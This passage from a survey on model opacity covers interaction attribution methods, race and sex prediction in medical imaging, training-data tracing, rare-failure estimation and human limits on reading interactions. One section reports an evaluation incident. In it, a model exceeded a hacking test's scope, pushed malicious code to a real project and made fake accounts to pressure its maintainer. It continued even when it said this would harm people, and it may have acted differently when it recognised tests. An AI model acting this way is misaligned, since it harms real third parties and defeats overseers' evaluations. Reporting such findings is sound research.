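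SPEX was tested on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. Faithfulness is the R² between the outputs of the model and of the formula SPEX fits to it, over 10,000 random mask patterns per input. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 percent more faithful than methods that give each word a single score. In one example with 128 sentences, three sentences together contained the answer to a question, and the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between those three.

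Most of the interactions involved fewer than five parts. But the error-correcting code was set up for about five, so the method would probably have missed larger ones. Kang and colleagues also warn that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries about tenfold by using another regularity, that the subsets of a strong interaction are usually strong too. To test this, they ran SPEX on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its formula had a faithfulness above 0.9. When they removed one part at a time from each strong interaction, the smaller set was also among the strong terms in more than 80 percent of cases. In the invented example, the pair would score only one half on this test, because "never" has a main effect and "fails" has none.

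Staircase functions, which networks learn easily, have the same structure. Boosted decision trees also learn them well, so ProxySPEX queries the model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the coefficients from the trees.

| Task | Parts of the input | Number of parts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
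| Questions about several articles | sentences | 64–128 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Questions that require counting or sorting | words | 256–512 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights |
| Matching images to captions | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

On average, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than the best formula without interactions. As the number of queries grew, that formula stopped improving, but ProxySPEX continued to improve. On the film reviews and captions, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set. SHAP values were much worse at predicting the outputs for masked inputs. Their R² could be negative, which means that always guessing the average output would have been better.

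For a given text, a short formula can often reproduce most of the variation in a model's output when parts of the text are removed. This is far from the random table in which every row is independent. But the evidence that interactions are low-order and follow the staircase pattern comes from methods that look for such terms, and the models tested are much smaller than today's leading chatbots.

### Unnatural inputs and local formulas

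Randomly masked reviews are unlike the reviews people send to a chatbot. If a review has at least 256 words, more than 99 percent of the test inputs are missing between 40 and 60 percent of them. A formula can therefore have a high R² and still be wrong about the original review with two or three words changed. Shuffling one of several correlated features causes a similar problem because it also produces unrealistic inputs.

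Several points support the use of masking. DistilBERT comes from a family of models trained to fill in masked words, so its training included the marker, although such training hides far fewer words at a time. Researchers can also mask whole sentences or documents, which leaves more natural text. Some tests don't depend on random masks. In one, Butler and colleagues used their formulas to pick the few parts whose removal should change the output most. Removing those parts from the original input changed the output over 20 percent more than removing the parts chosen by a formula without interactions. The match with the three sentences that people had marked is further evidence of this kind, though the parts people consider relevant may not be the ones that affect the model's output.

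The other objection is that each formula describes only one input. It predicts the model's output when words in a particular review are masked, but not when they are replaced with other words. A 300-word review has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ mask patterns, whereas a vocabulary of 10⁴ words allows 10¹²⁰⁰ texts of that length. A different review needs its own formula, perhaps with 200 different coefficients.

Someone asking about a single decision has little need for a formula that covers other inputs. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, changed so that the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. SPEX traced the error partly to a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version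 of the puzzle, which gives a developer a useful lead. A regulator who wants to know how the model treats all users would need to know how the formulas change from one input to the next, and a low order of interaction within each text doesn't show that.

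## Case studies from medical imaging and language models

People often discover opacity when a model does something that nobody can explain or that no test had revealed. Case studies of these surprises show that functional opacity occurs in real systems, but they can't show how common it is, because researchers write up the surprising cases and don't count the models that behaved as expected.

### Race in X-rays

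Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for recognising Black patients:

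| Type of scan | New images from the same dataset | Images from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| X-ray of the neck | 0.92 | – |
| X-ray of the hand | 0.91 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

Gichoya and colleagues then tested the explanations that a doctor might suggest.

| Candidate explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.52–0.55 |
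| Breast density | Predict race from it alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Different diseases | Use only X-rays without abnormal findings | 0.94 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from all of them, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |

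None of the candidates predicts race nearly as well as the X-rays do, and removing a candidate from the X-rays barely lowers the AUC. One result fits this pattern less well, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. However, balancing a dataset usually means discarding records, which can itself lower accuracy.

Gichoya and colleagues also tried to locate the signal within the image. They divided chest X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and some signal remained even at 4 × 4. When they filtered out the coarse structure, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but the networks still did well.

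These tests rule out a single obvious cue, but they don't show that the networks rely on interactions. Suppose that many independent, normally distributed cues are each as weak a guide to race as body mass index, with an AUC of 0.55. Adding 224 of them would give an AUC of 0.97. That function would be purely additive, but nobody could name what it responds to. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

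### How the images are taken

A network can also predict race without detecting any feature specific to race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network on heart ultrasound videos from one hospital system and tested it on videos from another. It predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.85, but their race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71.

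Duffy and colleagues then varied the imbalance of sex or age in the training data. In one version, 80 percent of the White patients were men and 80 percent of the other patients were women. Depending on the imbalance, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The highest values were close to what a network achieves when it predicts sex or age group directly. At that extreme, a network that detects only a patient's age group will look like a good detector of race. Even someone who knew its function perfectly couldn't explain its success without knowing the ages of the patients in each racial group.

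Duffy and colleagues don't extend this explanation to other kinds of scan. For chest X-rays it is incomplete at best, because age, sex, disease and build together yielded an AUC of only 0.65 in the study by Gichoya and colleagues.

Networks may also detect race from how staff take the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely because networks trained on images from a single hospital or machine still did well. But one hospital may X-ray some patients standing up and others in bed. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that images with higher collarbones got lower scores for Black race. A panel of experts suggested that this reflected curvature of the spine or bedside X-rays, in which the collarbones appear higher. However, both explanations predicted higher scores for Black race, so the researchers still couldn't say why collarbone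 height predicted race.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for cues with a system of language and vision models that describes how two sets of X-rays differ. The system proposes differences after examining 20 images from each set, then scores each proposal on the full sets. Shen and colleagues trained a network to predict race and gave RadDiff the images that the network had classified as White or Asian with more than 95 percent confidence.

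Most of the differences concerned procedures, such as where the tips of implanted catheters lay, rather than anatomy. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian patients' images emphasised that the images looked normal, compared with none for the White patients. Shen and colleagues compare this with Lotter's 2024 finding that some aspects of how X-rays are taken make patients of certain races appear less abnormal.

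The RadDiff paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction, but its evidence supports a weaker claim. On a benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, RadDiff's top answer was right 47 percent of the time. RadDiff also reports only differences that it can describe in words, and the network that predicts race may not use them.

A related question is whether networks trained to diagnose disease use race. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of Gichoya and colleagues' study, found that race could be predicted with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90 from a network trained only to re-identify patients. The network therefore carries information about race, but its output need not depend on that information. Testing this dependence directly would require changing only the race signal in an image, which nobody can do without knowing what the signal is.

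Developers can sometimes weaken such a dependence without identifying it. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) found that cropping chest X-rays to a box around the lungs can reduce networks' reliance on race without making their diagnoses less accurate. This fits Gichoya and colleagues' finding that the parts of the image outside the lungs reveal more about race than the lungs do.

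### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97, a result that also surprised eye doctors. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated it.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 175,825 photographs for *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, and it reached an AUC of 0.93, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. The network correctly classified 86.5 percent of photographs from the same collection and 78.6 percent of photographs from elsewhere, so some of what it learned may have been specific to the first collection.

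Heat maps, which colour each region of an image by its influence on the output, have not established what these networks respond to. The review reports that the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was important to Korot and colleagues' network, while another group's network relied on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Even a reliable heat map shows only where the signal is, so a doctor would still have to work out what differs there between men and women.

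Other researchers have tried to turn the signal into measurable features. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* describes an index of sex based on colour measurements from the photographs. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* compares the index with patients' health and habits. Doctors can compute the index and study what it relates to, which they can't do with an unnamed pattern. But a network may use different information to predict sex, and the second paper still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

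### Undisclosed training data

People who use a commercial language model usually can't examine its training data, whereas the hospital researchers could examine the images their networks had learned from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average of 37 for the first edition, from October 2023.

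These averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Part of the fall may therefore come from a harder test and a different set of companies. Even so, training data is one of the areas companies disclose least about. Judging by the index, major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

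The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The Act as adopted allows the European Commission to fine developers from August 2026.

The Act's preamble suggests that developers list their main datasets and describe other sources in general terms. An outsider could learn from such a summary that a model's training data included a particular news archive. The summary wouldn't show features of the joint distribution such as how often two claims appear together or which kinds of question the data never covers.

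### Matching outputs to training text

Some developers release their full training data along with the weights, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo language models. This data is public but too large for a person to read. It contains several trillion tokens, and reading one trillion at 250 words a minute would take more than 5,000 years.

People can search the data, however. The institute's tool for this comes from Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how the tool processes an answer:

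1. It splits the answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each word, it finds the longest sequence of tokens that also occurs in the training data.
3. It adjusts the ends of these sequences so that they don't cut words in half.
4. It discards any sequence that lies inside a longer one.

The search is fast because the tool's index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Each step of the search halves the range of possible positions, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps.

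In one example, the model writes a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match ends with "she won the 1988", and another begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". Dion did win that contest in 1988, but the matches show only that each phrase occurs in the training data, not that any document in it contains this fact. A false sentence that joined a phrase about one singer to a phrase about another could match just as well.

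A match also doesn't show that the matching text caused the answer. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them. *TRAK* (2023) treats this as a separate problem, that of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. One of its tests uses facts that a model gets right only after further training on a set of abstracts, so the researchers know the training made the difference. To check whether one document mattered, they would have to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model.

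The absence of a match also does not prove that the answer is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method on a score that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name interrupts the match, leaving short pieces that many documents share.

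Text matching can miss an influence on a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, a model came to favour owls after training on lists of numbers, so searching those lists for its statements about owls would have found nothing.

### Clean tests and rare failures

Developers can test a model's outputs even when nobody knows what the training data contained. But a limited number of tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that a clean series of tests leaves plausible:

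(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use.

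Estimating how often the rarest failures happen requires a method that doesn't involve waiting for them to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small language models. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a particular rare token would be the model's top-ranked output on eight kinds of artificial input.

The first approach, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that favours failures, instead of the real distribution P. She then weights each failure by the input's probability under P divided by its probability under Q, so that inputs that come up too often count for less:

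p = E_Q[1(x fails) · P(x)/Q(x)],

where 1(x fails) is 1 if the input x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a model fails only when 20 independent, fair yes/no features are all 1. That happens about once in a million inputs. If the tester makes each feature 1 with probability 0.9, 12 percent of the inputs cause a failure. Each failure then gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, about 0.0000078, and the average comes out at the correct one in a million.

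The second approach extrapolates from ordinary inputs. The tester records the internal signals that determine the model's output, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version, QLD, splits each recorded signal into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 10,000 inputs into 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the original inputs did.

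The following table gives the average error over the eight kinds of input in two sets of tests. The first row gives the error from guessing the same probability for every rare token.

| Method | Approach | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | – | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| GLD | extrapolation | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| QLD | extrapolation | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| ITGIS | importance sampling | 2.22 | 3.23 |
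| MHIS | importance sampling | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Importance sampling did better on average, but no method was best for every kind of input. For example, on hexadecimal strings in the second set, the error was 1.99 for MHIS and 6.80 for ITGIS.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains why importance sampling and extrapolation both struggle with the rarest outputs. Importance sampling often fails to find any input that triggers the output, and then estimates the probability as zero. Extrapolation assumes that the parts of the signal are independent once they are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on one another completely, as the XOR of two bits shows. In practice, this error mostly makes rare events look more common than they are.

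The paper proposes breaking the rare event into stages. If an input must pass nine thresholds to cause a failure, and one in ten inputs that reach each threshold passes it, the probability of failure is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A tester can estimate each factor from a moderate number of inputs, provided they can generate inputs that have passed the earlier thresholds.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query in a test is to produce a harmful output. The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of queries, so they extrapolate it to the much larger number the model will receive in use.

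All these methods depend on knowing what the inputs will be. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of every input, which Wu and Hilton had because they generated the inputs themselves. Nobody has those probabilities for the messages people will send to a chatbot.

### Answers that did not predict actions

Testers can also miss a common behaviour if they query the model in the wrong situation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations.

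In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

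With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

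They suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't have the information about its training needed to test this. The question and the unfinished task are different inputs, and a learned function need not give consistent outputs for them. Even a million correct answers to the question would therefore not show what the model does during the task. Observing the task would have been far more informative, because at a rate of nine in 43, the chance of seeing no unsanctioned action in 20 runs is under 1 percent.

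To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and four other models in 0.3 to 8 percent. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. These rates apply only to challenges of this kind. GPT-6 Astra's rate is especially hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its written reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

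Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that the challenge was a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The 3/n bound has the same problem, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass any number of tests and still fail often in real use.

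## Experiments on how many interacting variables people can follow

Räz left open how many features a function can have before a person can no longer grasp it. The answer depends on the person as well as the function, so psychologists and computer scientists have tested people directly. Their experiments can show that a supposedly readable model confuses people. But the experiments measure what a particular group managed in a few minutes with a particular display, so a failure doesn't prove that an expert with a month and a computer would also fail.

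### Interactions in bar charts

Suppose people like fresh cakes more than frozen ones, and the gap is wider for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction. If icing changes how much wider the gap is, the interaction is three-way. If this effect of icing depends on whether the cake is rich or low in fat, the interaction is four-way.

A bar chart of a four-way interaction between two-valued variables has 16 bars, one for each combination of values. A reader can measure the interaction by subtracting the bars in pairs, then subtracting the resulting differences in pairs, and so on until one number is left. That takes 3 subtractions for a two-way interaction, 7 for three-way, 15 for four-way and 31 for five-way.

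In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave people bar charts of interactions between variables. They chose interactions because all the variables have to be considered together, which makes the problem hard to break into easier parts. Thirty academics had to complete partial verbal descriptions of the interactions to match the charts (University of Queensland, *How much information is too much information?*, 2005).

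Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance. Confidence also fell as the interactions became more complex. Some people lost track with four variables, and one said that "everything fell apart".

In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 86 students a multiple-choice version about cakes, with two problems of each kind. The percentages in the table combine their two groups of students.

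| Problem | Bars | Correct answers | Students with both right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 75 of 86 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 65 of 86 | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 63 of 86 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 50 of 86 | 65 seconds |

The last two rows have the same number of bars and a similar amount of text, so the drop from 84 to 72 percent is probably due to the order of the interaction, not the amount of reading. Forgetting the chart can't explain the drop either, because it stayed on the screen until the student answered.

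Most students could still solve four-way problems, where guessing among four options would be right only 25 percent of the time. This fits the "soft limit" of about four related variables that Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. Du and Sun didn't test five-way interactions, so their study doesn't show whether students would also fall to chance on those.

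Memory research gives similar numbers, though it measures how many items people can hold in mind, not how many they can relate to one another. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compare this kind of model with one that allows seven items, and say that how to assess the limit is still debated. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes that a machine-learned rule can help people only if it fits within a "cognitive window", whose size differs between groups of people.

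Some developers set the limit lower. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, consider it evident that additive models stop being interpretable once they include interactions among three or more variables. The students' results suggest that most people can follow a single three-way interaction. But the students saw one or two interactions at a time, already separated from everything else, whereas someone reading a model has to combine many terms.

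### Models with visible weights

Even without interactions, a model can have too many terms to follow. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants all saw the same eight facts about each New York apartment and estimated its price with help from a linear model. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for all ordinary apartments, so any differences in participants' responses to those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

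In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than even people who saw no weights. The comparison with the eight-weight group was not planned, but the second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

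Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although on average they would have done better by accepting its predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million and the prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

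Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. The model's inflated price may also have influenced the estimates of people who could predict it well, since they had just written it down. Those who saw no weights apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the layout, which would have required an interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms that it didn't have. They therefore misjudged the function but priced the apartment better.

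In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual layout improved people's estimates, and showing the weights then made no significant difference. Without the message, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model.

These results come from lay people who were paid a flat $1.00 to $2.50 and used one kind of model. The eight-feature model also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which may have confused people for reasons unrelated to the number of features.

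Specialists can have trouble following even two features. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) studied logistic regression. This model is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability, because its last step converts log-odds to probability along an S-shaped curve.

In one example, one more unit of some feature multiplies a person's odds of default by five. Alice's risk is 10 percent, so her odds are 0.111. They rise to 0.556, a risk of 36 percent. Bob's risk rises from 25 to 62.5 percent. The same weight therefore adds 26 percentage points to Alice's risk and 37.5 to Bob's.

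Dervovic and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points for both of them. On public credit and bankruptcy data, this change barely affected how well the models ranked cases by risk, but the straight line rounds risks below about 7 percent to zero and those above about 93 percent to 100 percent.

The study tested both versions on 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan. Participants saw the weights of a two-feature model and its output for one input, and had to say how the output would change if one feature changed. Compared with the logistic version, the straight-line version raised the share of correct answers about the direction of the change only slightly (by 3 to 16 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence). It raised the share of correct answers about the size of the change by 23 to 50 points.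 With the logistic version, the most common answer about size was "don't know".

The study shows that publishing a model's weights may not be enough for even a skilled reader to predict its output. It doesn't show that specialists can't work with logistic regression, because participants didn't know what kind of model they were looking at. Anyone who recognises logistic regression can do Alice's calculation with a calculator. Participants were also poor judges of which version they could use. Thirteen found the straight-line version easier and one found the logistic version easier, but most chose neither.

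### Charts, practice and software

Some of the difficulty in following interacting variables comes from how they are displayed. Nadia Ali of the University of Huddersfield recorded people thinking aloud as they tried to understand six graphs of relationships among three variables. Many of those who saw line graphs misread them or couldn't interpret them, while those who saw bar graphs didn't make these errors. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* examines how skill with graphs reduces the effect of the format. A good chart can therefore prevent mistakes with three variables, but these results don't show that it would help anyone follow five.

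Another option is to draw a separate curve for each case. A model of bike rentals could have one curve for the time of day on working days and another for days off. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested such plots on 25 people, from novices to experts. After instructions on how to read the plots, participants correctly answered 83.2 percent of five warm-up questions about an artificial model. The plots get harder to use as more variables interact, because each further yes/no condition can double the number of curves, so a five-way interaction could need 16 curves for a single feature.

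Evidence on whether practice helps is limited. Before the cake problems, half of Du and Sun's students completed analogies such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to …", while the other half only judged whether finished analogies were consistent. The students who completed analogies took 60 seconds on four-way problems, compared with 70 for the others, but didn't get significantly more problems right. They also explained the concept of an interaction somewhat better afterwards. Because the warm-up was short, this result is weak evidence about the effect of years of statistical training.

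*FINCH* (2025) presents software that shows interactions step by step, adding one feature at a time to the group of cases on display. The participants, all very experienced with machine learning, quickly understood the display for one feature. Some took longer when more features were added, and the display of interaction effects was the hardest part, though with help all of them learned to use the software. Specialists can evidently read interactions with it, but these results don't establish that it lets them follow more variables than they could without it.

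Language models could explain a chart in words or answer questions about it. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) covers 48 papers on language models and charts, of which 25 report tests with users. The tests averaged about 14 participants, and nearly all consisted of watching people use the system, interviewing them and giving them a questionnaire. Such tests can show whether people find an assistant useful. To learn whether it increases the number of interacting variables people can follow, researchers would have to vary the number of variables, as Halford and colleagues did, and compare people's answers with and without the assistant.

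### Grouping features into concepts

People also get around the limit without special tools, and *Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways they do it. In segmentation, a person splits a task into smaller steps and does them one after another. In conceptual chunking, the person combines several variables into one. For example, speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver reads it as a single number on a dial.

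Segmentation explains how people can compute the parity of thirty features, even though all thirty interact, provided they already know the rule. They go through the features one by one and keep track only of whether the number present so far is odd or even.

When people chunk several variables into one concept, they temporarily can't see how those variables relate. A dial that shows speed doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. A loan officer who thinks of income, debts and loan size as "affordability" has fewer things to keep in mind, but can't tell an applicant which of the three to change without considering them separately again.

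It also works only if the model uses the grouped features in the same way. Suppose the output can be written as

f(income, debts, loan size, age) = g(affordability, age),

where affordability is calculated from the first three. The officer then has to follow only two variables. If age changes the effect of debts but not that of income, no such formula with this concept exists, and reasoning with it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

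*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls an explanation's basic units "cognitive chunks" and suggests that their number and form may affect how useful the explanation is. An expert might prefer "neurological disorder" to a list of diseases, or "chair" to a collection of pixels. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) tests a related idea by attributing an image model's output to shapes. In a study with 42 participants, accuracy depended significantly on the explanation method, and the improvement with shapes held across levels of expertise. Decision times did not differ significantly. These results support using meaningful units, but the study didn't measure how many interacting shapes a person can follow.

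Some high-order interactions describe a single recognisable case. *Learning High-Order Interactions via Targeted Pattern Search* (2021) argues that interactions among categories stay highly interpretable because each one means only that several characteristics occur together. For example, a bank's rule might reject applicants who are self-employed, rent their home, are under 25 and have missed a payment. The rule includes a four-way interaction, but a reader can picture the kind of person it excludes. Halford and colleagues chose problems that are hard to simplify in this way, so their limit may not apply to such rules.

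### Experts with more time

Participants who scored at chance on five-way problems couldn't work out the relations in their heads, but people can still calculate a five-way interaction. A person with paper can do the 31 subtractions in a few minutes, and a computer can do them instantly. Some of the participants in these studies were academics or AI specialists, but none of the experiments gave an expert weeks to study one model with their usual software.

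Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, argue that time can make up for limited capacity if people can reason about a model's parts independently. A reader can understand two small parts, combine them into a larger one and continue from there. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar present this as a reason to build models in a particular way, not as an experimental result.

How much extra time helps depends on the number of parts. Thirty features have 27,405 possible four-way interactions. At the pace of Du and Sun's students, reading a chart of each would take about 495 hours, or twelve working weeks. At their accuracy, the reader would misread about 7,800 of the charts. Reading 200 terms, about as many as the short formulas for film reviews needed, would take under four hours at the same pace, after which the reader would know how the model responds when words are removed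 from one review.
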